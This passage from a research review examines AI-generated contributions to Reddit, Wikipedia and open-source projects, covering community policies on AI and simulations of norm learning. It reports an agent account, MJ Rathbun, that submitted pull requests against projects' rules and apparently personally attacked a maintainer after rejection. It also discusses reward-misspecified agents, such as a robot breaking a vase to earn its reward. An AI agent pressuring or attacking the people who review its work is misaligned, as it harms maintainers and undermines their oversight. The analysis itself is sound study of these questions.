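Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 moderators of Reddit communities that restrict AI-generated content. Nine said that such content fell short of their forum's standards. Their complaints about invented facts and sources describe the models of 2023 and may no longer apply.

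Ten moderators worried about relationships between members, a concern that better models won't necessarily address. On r/explainlikeimfive, where people explain difficult subjects simply, a moderator objected even to accurate AI answers because the site is "for people to write in their own words". r/WritingPrompts exists so that writers can practise, and somebody who posts a chatbot's story gets no practice.

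Moderators also found forums harder to govern. Eight described malicious uses, including automated accounts that built up a reputation score before trying to sway opinion. The moderators' ways of recognising AI text were slow and unreliable. Members had begun accusing one another of using AI, which one moderator of a political forum considered uncivil.

Several moderators nevertheless accepted some uses of AI. One from r/AskHistorians did not object to an expert writing an answer in German and translating it with ChatGPT, because the knowledge would still be the expert's. At the time, only 4% of the subreddits that Lloyd and colleagues checked had rules about AI, so these moderators' views can't be taken to represent Reddit as a whole.

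For *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 Wikipedia editors who had used language models in their edits. The experienced editors knew which suggestions would be acceptable on Wikipedia, and they mostly did well. One used ChatGPT to polish a section, and the editor who had written it said the result was better than he had ever seen before. A newcomer reread his AI-generated text several times and still couldn't tell what to remove until another editor pointed it out.

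Zhou and colleagues argue that newcomers who start with AI-written articles miss the small tasks through which editors used to learn the norms. They also heard of editors attacking an article because AI had written it.

### What larger surveys add

Interviews can't show how common a concern is. Surveys do somewhat better, though people still choose whether to answer. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers. On projects with more than 50 contributors, 63% of maintainers were concerned about burnout and 60% about the quality of contributions (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). The three-point difference could easily represent only two or three people. On smaller projects, quality was the main worry (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

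Most maintainers (71%) said AI made it easier for newcomers to start contributing. But only 13% said it had improved trust in their community, and 53% said it hadn't. Maintainers were more likely to say that newcomers now needed extra mentoring than that they needed less. Respondents also estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI work, but this figure combines 111 people's guesses.

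CNCF (2026) published milder interim results from a survey of 133 people who worked on nearly 100 projects. Most gave AI-generated contributions the same review as any others, and very few rejected them automatically. Their main worries were security, licences and the burden on reviewers. The loss of human contact wasn't among them, though CNCF doesn't say whether the survey offered it as an answer.

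In a third survey, Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which remedies they were likely to adopt. Stricter automated checks came first (73%), and 67% were likely to ask contributors to show that they understood their own changes. Only 34% expected to bring more people into sorting and reviewing submissions, which may reflect a shortage of volunteers more than the respondents' values.

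### Maintainers who welcome the change

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal programs. He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI, though this is his impression of one project. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) reports that only 5.32% of commits to widely used packages in July 2026 declared any AI involvement. Many people don't declare it, however.

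De Icaza (2026) writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that AI-written fixes have gone from wrong or superficial to roughly right in the past year. Users who once sent only complaints now send detailed fixes, and he is grateful even when the code needs more work, because each fix shows him a real user's problem. He has less patience for "Promptsplainers", who paste a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces.

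His arrangement may be hard to copy, because he alone decides what enters the library and he pays for AI tools that review each change before he reads it closely. Whether every pull request reflects a real problem, as he believes, depends on who sends it. The maintainers at EuroPython described people who opened many pull requests on well-known projects to improve their CVs, and such people may never have used the software.

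De Icaza also describes what a project can lose by refusing AI-assisted work. He offered a tested bug fix to Godot, a game engine, and disclosed how he had used AI. Godot rejected the fix under its rules. His team has 60 to 80 other improvements that it can keep in its own copy of the engine, where Godot's users won't benefit from them.

In 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, described it as overwhelmed by worthless AI-generated security reports. Zorz reports that by April 2026 Stenberg said these had stopped and he was getting more and more good reports, almost all made with AI's help. Better models may explain much of this change, but in January curl had also stopped paying rewards for reports, which removed one reason to send bad ones.

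Ben Balter, by contrast, ran the agents himself. He had almost abandoned WP Document Revisions, a WordPress plugin, and made only four commits in 2024. By early November 2026 it had received 756 commits that year, 478 of them from his agents. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) says he read every change and made the decisions himself.

Because Balter controlled his agents, he could limit their work to what he had time to review. He knew what the plugin was for, so the agents didn't have to work it out, and after four failed attempts he had learned how to direct one. A maintainer who receives code from a stranger's agent has none of these advantages. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) adds that developers considered other people's AI-generated code harder to maintain than their own, though they may have judged their own less harshly. Balter's account is therefore good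 evidence that agents can make maintenance enjoyable for the person directing them, but not that maintainers would enjoy receiving work from other people's agents.

### Comparing what people say with what they do

Volunteers who are struggling have more reason to join a discussion about AI than those who aren't. Afroz and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to the blogs, Reddit threads and emails they collected, many of which described a flood of pull requests from one-time contributors. To check these accounts, they forecast what would have happened in 294 popular repositories in 2025 if earlier trends had continued.

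The repositories received about 520 more pull requests a week than forecast, which is fewer than two each. One-time contributors accounted for only about 25 of these, but the share of their pull requests that maintainers merged was 18% lower than forecast. These figures support the complaint about quality better than the complaint about volume, although maintainers may also have become quicker to refuse strangers. A few projects could have had much larger increases than the average, and the problem may have grown since. Raskin and colleagues found that the number of pull requests marked as slop peaked in May 2026.

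The reasons people give may also differ from the ones they act on. In the cases Raskin and colleagues studied, some maintainers gave no firmer reason for closing a pull request than that it looked like AI. A maintainer who reacts this way might later say, and sincerely believe, that they closed it because of the need to train newcomers.

Actions are better evidence of what maintainers value when they have to give something up. An organisation that leaves Google Summer of Code loses newcomers it wanted, so its complaint about overload is credible. One maintainer at EuroPython redid a bot's small fixes by hand to avoid crediting an agent. This took extra time and made the software no better than the bot's fixes would have, so the maintainer must have cared a good deal about who gets credit.

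### Five purposes that can conflict

Most of what maintainers and moderators want to protect serves one of five purposes. Mutual obligation here means that contributors and maintainers owe each other something, such as a considered reply in return for a careful review.

| Purpose | How AI can serve it | How AI can damage it |
|---|---|---|
| A usable product | Balter's agents do upkeep that he had put off | A project gains many small modules that are costly to maintain |
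| Training successors | A mentor uses AI to answer a newcomer's questions faster | A newcomer skips the debugging that would have taught judgement |
| Mutual obligation | A user sends a fix instead of only a complaint | A contributor lets a chatbot answer the reviewer |
| Human knowledge or testimony | A historian translates an answer from German | A member posts a chatbot's answer as their own |
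| Enjoyment | A maintainer returns to a neglected project | A mentor who liked teaching ends up correcting a machine |

A contribution can serve one purpose and undermine another. In 2017 a stranger named Neil James reported a bug in Balter's plugin. He went on to make more than a thousand contributions and largely maintained the plugin while Balter was busy elsewhere. If an agent had fixed that bug before James noticed it, users would have had a better plugin that week, but the project might never have gained its co-maintainer.

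Agents still don't have to leave bugs alone in case somebody like James comes along. Even with his help, the plugin once went 14 months without a release, although more than 2,000 sites used it, including the UK Ministry of Justice's intranet. An agent would need to find out whether the project lacked fixes or people, and it couldn't learn this from the bug report alone.

An agent can't always infer a community's rule on AI from its purpose. r/WritingPrompts bans all use of AI because its members are there to practise writing. A maintainer whom Afroz and colleagues interviewed said his project was extremely lenient about AI because it, too, was meant for education.

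## Policy texts: what communities have written about AI contributions

Most written rules on AI contributions are very new. *We Permit the Use of AI, but...* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) tracks 92 GitHub files that contain only a project's AI policy. Projects created 8 of them in 2025 and 84 in 2026. Wikipedia, however, has had rules for automated editing since long before language models.

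### How Wikipedia approves a bot

A conventional bot is a program that repeats a fixed task, such as repairing a certain kind of broken link. On the English Wikipedia, getting one approved usually takes five steps:

1. Request: the operator describes the task publicly, including how many edits the bot would make and whether a person would supervise it. The bot has its own account, so that editors can tell its work from its operator's.
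2. Discussion: any editor can comment. The operator has to show that the community wants the task done as well as that the program works.
3. Trial: a member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, may allow a limited run of, say, 50 edits.
4. Decision: editors inspect the trial edits, and the group approves the bot, refuses it or asks for another trial.
5. Supervision: the approval covers only that task. The operator must respond to complaints, and an administrator can block the bot if it malfunctions.

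Besides catching faults before a bot can damage thousands of articles, the process ensures that editors know whom to contact.

A short trial is informative for a conventional bot because it does much the same thing every time. It is less informative for an agent that chooses its own subjects, because the agent's later edits may differ from those in the trial. Even if they were similar, fifty faultless edits would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6%. Wikipedia's process would therefore suit an agent with one narrow task much better than one with a general instruction to improve articles.

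### From Stack Overflow's ban to Wikipedia's

In December 2022, moderators of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released days earlier. The answers looked convincing but were often wrong, and people could post them much faster than volunteers could check them.

Two operating-system projects introduced bans in 2024 for partly different reasons. Gentoo's council cited copyright and ethics as well as quality. Yang and colleagues quote NetBSD's developers as treating AI-generated code as "presumed to be tainted code", meaning that it might carry somebody else's copyright. Nobody may add it without written approval from the project's core team. More accurate models would help with Stack Overflow's problem but would not remove this copyright risk.

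In March 2026 the English Wikipedia's editors extended their rule against writing new articles with AI to cover generating or rewriting any article text. The two main exceptions let editors use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, as long as it adds no content, and to help translate an article, if they can check the result. In both cases a person knows what the text should say before using the model, so an agent editing alone could not qualify, however well it writes.

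Bans have since spread beyond operating systems. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey by the software analyst firm RedMonk, lists the image editor GIMP and the game OpenTTD among the projects with bans.

Projects often borrow one another's wording. Buquet, in *CONTRIBUTING*, copied a ban from another project, GoToSocial, into a software library's guide. The ban's stated grounds are the treatment of the workers who filter training data and of the people whose work the models learn from, and it ends, "Ethically, it sucks." Projects can also change the rules they borrow. In 2023 the Apache Software Foundation recommended that contributors label AI-generated work, and the OpenInfra Foundation later adopted the label and made it compulsory. An agent that recognises a clause from elsewhere still has to check how this project applies it.

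### How many projects ban AI?

Researchers have gone from reading a handful of policies to reading hundreds. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) analysed 13 policy documents. Later studies were much larger, except for *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026), which compared six organisations in depth. For *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), Hora and Robbes searched popular projects' contributing guides for words such as "LLM" and read the matches. The study with Zacchiroli extended this search.

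| Study | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, March 2026 | 67 projects and communities with rules on AI | 14 mainly prohibit AI, 40 set special conditions for it, 13 rely on ordinary quality rules |
| Hora and Robbes, May 2026 | 118 policies from 1,000 popular repositories | 51% welcome AI, 27% permit it, 22% discourage it |
| Manita and Amari, June 2026 | 6 organisations chosen for their different positions | Scores from 7 to 20 out of 30 |
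| Hora and colleagues, September 2026 | 281 policies: 245 from 2,000 popular repositories and 36 from other well-known projects and organisations | 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code, 14.9% forbid it |
| RedMonk, updated during 2026 | About 86 organisations | 72 have a formal policy |

The studies report different shares of projects opposed to AI, partly because they count different things. The 22% that Hora and Robbes report includes both outright bans and milder statements, such as that of the social network Mastodon, whose developers "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions. The later figure of 14.9% covers only policies that forbid AI in code. Hora and colleagues see no early sign of a move towards restriction, since the permissive share rose from 78% to 83.3% between the two studies. But the categories and the sample both changed, so the rise is weak evidence of a trend.

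Yang and colleagues classified the 67 projects by their main reasoning and counted 14 (21%) as prohibitionist. But 43% of the projects that set special conditions also exclude some kinds of AI input, such as fully AI-generated pull requests, so at least 30 of the 67 (45%) have some exclusion.

The samples also differ. Yang and colleagues found 37 of their cases among GitHub's 800 most popular repositories and the other 30 by following links from those projects' discussions. This method is good for finding unusual rules, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how common they are, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that it does. RedMonk compiled its list by hand and extended it with readers' suggestions, which probably favours policies that people were already talking about.

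These shares also count only projects that have a policy. Hora and colleagues found a policy in only 245 of the 2,000 popular repositories, about 12%. Even if all 42 bans on AI code came from those repositories, they would cover about 2% of the 2,000.

Manita and Amari scored each organisation from 0 to 5 on six subjects, including disclosure, licensing and enforcement. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, scored highest, with 20 points, and the Linux Foundation lowest, with 7. The totals combine scores for different concerns, so a low total may mean only that an organisation was writing about a different problem. For example, Apache and the Linux Foundation each score 4 for licensing and 0 for human oversight, while Matplotlib scores 1 for licensing and 4 for human oversight.

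The scores are more useful for finding gaps. None of the six policies limits how much work reaches reviewers, but some other projects do. Jaeger, a tool for monitoring software systems, limits how many pull requests a new contributor can have open at once, according to Yang and colleagues.

### What the rules are for

Projects can ban AI contributions for different reasons. The maintainers of QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, decline contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content" because they consider the copyright position unsettled. A court ruling might change their minds, but it wouldn't resolve Buquet's ethical objection. The maintainers of Immich, a photo manager, ask people not to send generated pull requests because these tend to need so much back-and-forth. That objection could weaken as agents improve. An agent should respect the ban in all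 three cases, but its operator can judge from the reason for the ban whether an exception is worth asking for.

Nearly half of the 281 policies contain disclosure rules, which are meant to help reviewers decide how closely to check a contribution. Anyone who uses AI on a contribution to Deno, a system for running JavaScript, "must disclose this in your PR description". Projects disagree about the details. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, requires a line in the commit message that names the tool and model, but forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that coding agents often add. The Linux kernel's developers stopped requiring model names because they didn't want to give companies free advertising. Godot presumes changes of under 15 lines are trivial, while other projects ask for disclosure of "significant" use without defining it. An agent that used the same disclosure everywhere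 would break some project's rule, so it needs to check each project's format.

Contributors also have reasons to disclose their AI use or keep quiet about it. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) describes crediting AI as strategic communication rather than simple transparency.

Accountability rules give reviewers a person who can explain a change and repair it later. For CloudNativePG, which runs databases on cloud systems, "The AI generated it" is "never an acceptable answer". The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, tell contributors to stay away if they can't explain their changes without AI. An agent could probably explain its code fluently, but the maintainers also want somebody who will still be responsible for the code next year.

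Rules against autonomous agents keep a person between the software and the reviewers. The developers of the text editor Zed write, "we don't accept contributions from autonomous agents." Hora and colleagues found 26 such prohibitions in the 281 policies, or about 9%. The 13.8% they report is the share of all the countermeasures against slop in their sample.

An agent that searched only for an explicit ban would therefore miss most of the places where it isn't welcome. About two-thirds of the policies (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, such as a person who has reviewed and understood the change, and only three allow full automation. An autonomous contribution breaks the requirement for human involvement even if the policy never mentions agents.

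SymPy, a Python library for algebra, wrote its AI rules on the assumption that a person would be using the AI. When the account behind MJ Rathbun also sent a pull request there, members noticed that the rules didn't mention agents, but they still rejected the contribution. Manita proposed an explicit rule about agents, which SymPy had not adopted by May 2026. Manita and Amari call this an unresolved gap in the written rules, though the rejection suggests that in practice the rules already covered agents.

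Some projects reserve easy tasks for people so that they can learn from them. The *Policy on generative AI* of silx, a scientific Python library, forbids AI for issues marked as easy: "The value of solving those is for a human to learn by doing". LLVM also excludes AI from good first issues. The Carpentries also rejects AI-generated comments and discussion on these issues, which stops people from posting an AI-generated solution as a comment.

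Projects that allow AI-written code often don't allow AI-written messages. Hora and colleagues found that 78 policies forbid AI-generated comments, reviews or other communication, nearly twice as many as forbid AI in code. The developers of Nix, a tool for managing software packages, write that "Human communication must remain human". An agent working for a Nix contributor could help with the patch but should let the contributor write the reply to the reviewer. Some projects make exceptions for translation.

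### How Matplotlib spelled out a purpose

Matplotlib's contributing guide changed considerably between versions 3.10.5 and 3.11.0 of the library.

| Subject | Guide for version 3.10.5 | Guide for version 3.11.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated comments | Contributors should "be wary" of posting them | People may use AI to translate or proofread their own words |
| Agents | No rule | They may not open issues or pull requests, or comment |
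| AI-assisted code | Contributors must understand it and be able to explain it | They must also have been able to solve the problem without AI |
| Disclosure | The pull request form links to the AI rules | The form asks whether and how the contributor used AI |
| Good first issues | Particularly suited to new contributors | Meant to bring in newcomers who may stay, so maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests |
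| Time for a first task | One to two weeks | At most a few days for an easy issue |

The rule against agents predates the policy's final wording. On 23 February 2026, Golin (2026) copied the policy from the guide for Matplotlib's development version and proposed that NuttX, an operating system for small devices, adopt it. The copied text already forbade people to post AI-generated content "via automated tooling such as bots or agents".

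On 12 February, Larson (2026) wrote in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* that Matplotlib had closed MJ Rathbun's pull request under its published policy. Manita and Amari quote the wording of version 3.11.0 as the rule that applied, but Golin's copy of the guide shows that it still had different wording nearly two weeks after the pull request was closed.

Mistakes are easier to make when a project has several guides. An agent that opened Matplotlib's guide for version 3.10.5 instead of the one for the development version would have found no rule against agents and missed the project's position.

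The explanation of good first issues now makes little difference to an autonomous agent, which is not allowed to contribute to any issue, but it matters more to an agent helping a person. If a beginner asks for a finished solution to a good first issue, an agent that knows only the rule might refuse, or write the code and warn that the maintainers would close the pull request. If the agent also understands the rule's purpose, it could offer to explain the relevant code and let the beginner write the fix. Matplotlib lists help with understanding existing code among the acceptable uses of AI.

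The new guide also sets higher expectations for human contributors. The old one answered "100% yes!" to readers wondering whether they had anything to contribute, while the new one tells those without a particular interest to get experience using the library first. Matplotlib doesn't attribute this change to AI, but the new advice may discourage some of the newcomers whom the good first issues are meant to attract.

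### "Judge the code, not the coder"

MJ Rathbun's complaint was self-serving, but there is a serious case for its slogan. Users benefit from a correct fix whoever wrote it. Open-source projects have long accepted work from strangers using made-up names, which protects people who might face prejudice because of their age, nationality or lack of qualifications. Maintainers who judge only the work also don't have to guess who used AI, so they are less likely to accuse a person who writes like a chatbot.

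Python's core developers come fairly close to this view. In their *Guidelines for using AI tools*, they reserve the right to close unproductive submissions "regardless of whether AI tools were used or not". The announcement, *Updated guidelines for using AI tools when contributing to CPython*, says, "A thoughtful contribution, AI-assisted or not, is always welcome."

One difficulty is that somebody has to judge the submissions. Yang and colleagues quote a description of AI-assisted submissions to Metasploit, a security-testing tool, that looked very neat but "did nothing it said it did". When tidy code took effort to write, tidiness was some evidence of care, and reviewers could use it to decide what to read first. Now that they can't, the sender's record is one of the few remaining clues that are quick to check. This is a good argument for considering who sent the code, but a weaker one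 for excluding AI, since some people have a record of sound AI-assisted work. Relying on records is also hard on beginners, who don't have one.

Accountability matters because a project has to maintain code after merging it. A patch from a person who will help when it breaks is more valuable than an identical patch from an agent whose operator ignores messages, but a reviewer can't tell them apart by reading the code.

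The slogan fits good first issues worst of all, because even a perfect patch from an agent trains nobody.

The same dispute arose on a smaller scale during the vote at NuttX. A contributor called Laczen thought the ban on automated posting was too strict. Laczen argued that a person might write the code and use AI to explain it to reviewers, especially if English was not their first language, and considered automatic submission a natural next step. Laczen proposed wording that would have punished only low-value results. Golin accepted the use of AI for help with language but objected to automatic submission because no person would be involved.

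Laczen's version would be fairer to a careful operator, but maintainers would have to review each submission to know whether it was low-value. Golin's version saves them that work but turns away some good contributions.

SciPy, another scientific Python project, has debated whether first-time contributors should be allowed to write code with AI. In the discussion *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI*, one participant suggested closing poor contributions under a general rule against low-effort work. The discussion also cites mypy, a tool for checking Python code, whose developers are neutral about AI in general but discourage newcomers from using it. They want "long-term contributors who have good understanding of mypy code". A rule against low-effort work would not serve that aim, because a newcomer could put a lot of effort into directing a model and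 still learn little about mypy.

Even maintainers who don't mind which tools people use usually consider the contributor as well as the code. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a tool for customising the command line, write, "We're not interested in policing tooling. We're interested in accountability." Python's developers may block someone who repeatedly sends unproductive work. These projects disagree with stricter ones about whether using AI is itself enough reason for suspicion. It probably isn't for an ordinary bug fix that a person understands and will take responsibility for, unless the project has a legal or ethical objection. Better and cheaper automatic review would strengthen the case for judging only the code, except on tasks meant to train people.

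### Rules on paper and in practice

The penalties in a policy don't show how often maintainers apply them. Manita and Amari gave Matplotlib the top score for enforcement because its policy provides for bans and reports to GitHub, but Shambaugh chose not to ban MJ Rathbun immediately, even after a personal attack. An agent that had read only the policy would have expected a harsher response, while his response might have led an agent that hadn't read the policy to underestimate the rule.

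We also can't tell from the policy texts how many contributors comply, or whether a policy improves anything. Chen and colleagues, cited by Hora and colleagues, studied 385 policies and found that adopting one was associated with more disclosure and richer discussion during review. This is encouraging, but projects that write a policy may already have been paying more attention to their contributors.

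Policies also change quickly. Projects had revised about half of the 92 dedicated files at least once. Most of the revisions whose reasons were clear tightened or clarified the rules, and two added a ban on using AI for easy issues that come with instructions. But the developers of NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, removed their ban on AI-generated pull requests and wrote guidance for coding agents instead. An agent that relied on a saved copy of a policy could break a new rule or avoid a project that now allows AI contributions.

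It can be hard to tell whether a project has an AI policy. Manita and Amari treated CPython, the main version of Python, as having no AI-specific policy in February 2026. Yang and colleagues, who also examined policies as they stood that month, report that CPython's developers might close unproductive AI-generated submissions and block people who kept sending them. An agent that makes one quick search can easily get this wrong, since even researchers studying AI policies can disagree about it.

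Hora and colleagues found no policy in 88% of popular repositories. Some of these repositories probably have rules on a separate website or in a past discussion. Others may not have needed a rule yet, or their maintainers may think the ordinary standards are enough. These maintainers might welcome a tested fix from an agent, or close it immediately. An agent can't tell which from the missing policy, so it has to look at how they have treated similar contributions.

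## Simulations: learning a norm from what others do and punish

When a project has no policy on AI, an agent has to infer what the maintainers want from how they behave. Methods of inference are hard to test on a real project because nobody has a complete list of its unwritten norms to check the answers against. In a simulation, researchers can write the norms themselves, hide them from a newcomer and see how many it finds. Most of the simulations below are small game worlds where simulated players gather food on a grid.

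### Filling the gaps in an instruction

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goals people give to AI systems with contracts. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Nobody can foresee every such event, and listing even the foreseeable ones would take too long. People also leave out terms that no court could check. Economists call such contracts incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system's goals are incomplete for much the same reasons.

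Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot will knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A person paid per box would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows that others would blame her for breaking one, and she would probably feel bad about it. Lawyers call such unstated obligations implied terms.

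A rule against breaking vases wouldn't solve the problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, a broken vase may not matter, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict which actions a particular community would judge wrong, and to count that judgement against those actions. This is different from learning one person's preferences, since even an agent that knew its operator's preferences perfectly could have missed that Matplotlib was keeping some bugs for beginners.

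Measuring success can make such gaps worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, who argued that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than paying them by test scores, because teachers paid by scores would neglect skills that the tests don't measure. Similarly, an agent rewarded for merged pull requests has no incentive to consider whether a beginner learned anything.

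### What someone like me does here

People usually fill these gaps without much thought. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, explain how, using three questions from earlier work by March and Olsen: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this?

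In their model, people answer by completing a pattern from memory, much as a language model continues a text. For example, Alice is hungry and sees an apple and a banana. She likes apples, so she would normally take the apple. If she remembers that Bob asked her to save it for him, she takes the banana this time. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she avoids apples everywhere. An agent that reads a closed pull request has to make the same distinction, because the maintainer may have refused only that change or every change of that kind.

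Leibo and colleagues define a norm by a community's settled pattern of approval and disapproval. They call its content arbitrary because the community could have settled on something else. Django and Flask, for example, settled on opposite rules about issue numbers.

The second question is hard for agents to answer. A beginner can see what other beginners have done with good first issues, but in early 2026 there was little precedent for what an agent should do with one. MJ Rathbun's instructions described it as a "scientific programming God", which didn't help answer the question. The agent might have done better to ask what an experienced developer does with a task that a project has set aside for beginners.

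### Learning from public punishment

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built simulated players that learn which behaviour their group punishes. One player punishes another by zapping it with a beam. The method has four parts:

1. Observe: whenever one player has the chance to zap another, all players receive a record of what the first player saw and whether it fired.
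2. Predict: each player uses these records to train its own classifier, which estimates whether the group would punish what it sees.
3. Enforce: a player gets a bonus for zapping someone when its classifier predicts punishment. If it zaps someone when the classifier predicts none, it loses twice as much.
4. Comply: getting zapped is costly, so players learn to avoid whatever provokes it.

The bonus rewards players only for punishing in line with the group. They learn to obey because the others punish them.

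In one game, players plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting only one colour. But half the players prefer red and half prefer green, and everyone would rather eat than plant. In the other game, players must agree which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, and enough of them must do the cleaning. The researchers ran the first game 20 times and the second 10 times, and compared the results with those of ordinary learners that had no classifier.

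Groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more on average in both games. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the other, so the improvement must have come from how players used zaps rather than from less punishment.

Some groups settled on blue berries, which none of their players preferred. If a group happened to plant blue early and punish players who didn't, the classifiers learned that pattern and reinforced it. The method helps a group agree on a norm, but the norm can be bad.

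Players that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as players with access to all the records. By analogy, an agent should learn more from a project's whole history of closed pull requests than from the few it has submitted itself. But in the game, every missed chance to punish counted as approval. That would be a serious mistake on GitHub, where a maintainer who hasn't objected to a pull request may not have read it.

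The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps, because otherwise the early gains faded. They aren't sure why, but one possibility is that once punishment had ended a behaviour, the classifiers had no more examples of it and lost what they had learned about the group's disapproval. Real records similarly lack examples of disapproval for norms that nobody breaks.

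However, a frozen classifier can't detect when a norm changes. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that machines trained on old examples could perpetuate outdated norms. An agent that had stopped learning might still obey NetBox's old ban on AI-generated pull requests.

### How a pointless rule can help

Communities enforce some rules that seem useless. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such rules could still benefit a group.

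Eight players at a time gathered berries worth four points each. One kind was poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating one, a player began earning only one point per berry. The delay made it hard for players to work out which berry had harmed them. A player who zapped another normally lost 20 points, and the target lost 35.

The researchers compared three versions of the game. The first had no rules. In the second, when a player ate the poisonous berry, the other players saw it change colour, and anyone who zapped that player gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third version treated one harmless berry in the same way.

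Groups did better with the useful rule than with no rules, even though each justified zap lowered the group's total score by 20 points. Adding the pointless rule improved their results further. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, located this advantage in the middle stages of learning.

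Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. A second rule gives players more offenders to punish, and a player that has learned to punish violations of one rule can do the same for another. Once punishment becomes reliable, players learn more quickly which berries to avoid.

This is a poor reason for a software project to invent pointless rules, because maintainers don't need practice at closing pull requests and are already short of time. The study is more useful as a warning to newcomers, who usually can't tell which rules are pointless. Köster and colleagues mention cultures that soak maize in an alkaline solution before eating it, which prevents long-term harm to health, though the people who do it often don't know that. An agent that ignored every norm whose purpose it couldn't find would also ignore useful ones like this.

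### Learning from what people do

A newcomer that learns norms only from its own punishments has to offend people first. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) developed a way to learn norms by watching others, without any punishment. If several players walk past ripe apples that they would normally want, there may be a norm against taking them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also proposes looking for norms in collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain.

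The newcomer starts with a list of possible norms and a probability for each. After every step it updates each probability with a form of Bayes' rule:

Pₜ₊₁(ν) ∝ π(a | h, s, ν) × Pₜ(ν)

Here ν is a possible norm, and Pₜ(ν) is the probability that it is in force, given what the newcomer has seen up to step t. The others' latest actions are a, the history so far is h, and the current situation is s. The probability that the others would act this way if ν were in force is π, and ∝ means "is proportional to". To estimate π, the newcomer calculates how valuable each action would be to a player who obeys ν, and assumes players tend to choose the more valuable actions.

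Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a world with apple trees, a river that gets dirty and separate territories. Three experienced players followed five norms. One was not to take apples from someone else's territory, and another was that players in the cleaner's role had to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. The newcomer had 68 possible norms to consider and 300 steps to learn from. The researchers repeated the test 13 times.

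By the end, the newcomer had given a probability of at least 0.95 to an average of 83% of the real norms, or roughly four of the five. It had also given that probability to about nine norms that didn't exist, so only 32% of the norms it accepted at that level were real.

Some of the imaginary norms came from coincidences. The cleaners kept the river from getting very dirty, so the newcomer hardly ever saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty, and sometimes concluded that moving then was forbidden. Other imaginary norms were near-duplicates of real ones. An agent that made such mistakes in a software project would be too cautious and might hold back useful fixes.

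The newcomer also missed a real norm because the others found it hard to follow. Farmers were supposed to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to catch up with them first. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4. Similarly, if a project's maintainers try to answer every beginner within two days but often fail, an agent might conclude that they don't care about answering.

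In another experiment, new players repeatedly replaced old ones. A norm against taking too many apples survived even when each player lasted only 50 steps, but the groups tended to forget their obligations even when players lasted 600. Each obligation applied to only one role, so newcomers had few examples to learn from. Mentoring beginners may be hard to learn for the same reason if only one or two maintainers do it.

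### A worked example

We can apply the same reasoning by hand to an invented case. An agent finds an easy bug in a project and tries to work out whether the maintainers are reserving it for learners. Based on similar projects, it starts with a probability of 0.3 that they are.

The agent then sees that the maintainers have discussed the bug but left the easy fix undone. Suppose the chance of them doing this is 0.6 if they are reserving the bug and 0.1 if they aren't. The agent multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance, which gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for "reserved" and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for "not reserved". The new probability that the bug is reserved is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72.

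Next, someone offers to mentor whoever takes the bug. Suppose the chance of such an offer is 0.7 if the bug is reserved and 0.2 if it isn't. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities gives 0.72 × 0.7 = 0.504 and 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.056, so the probability that the bug is reserved rises to 0.504 / (0.504 + 0.056) = 0.90. Whether that is high enough to leave the bug alone depends on how bad a mistake would be.

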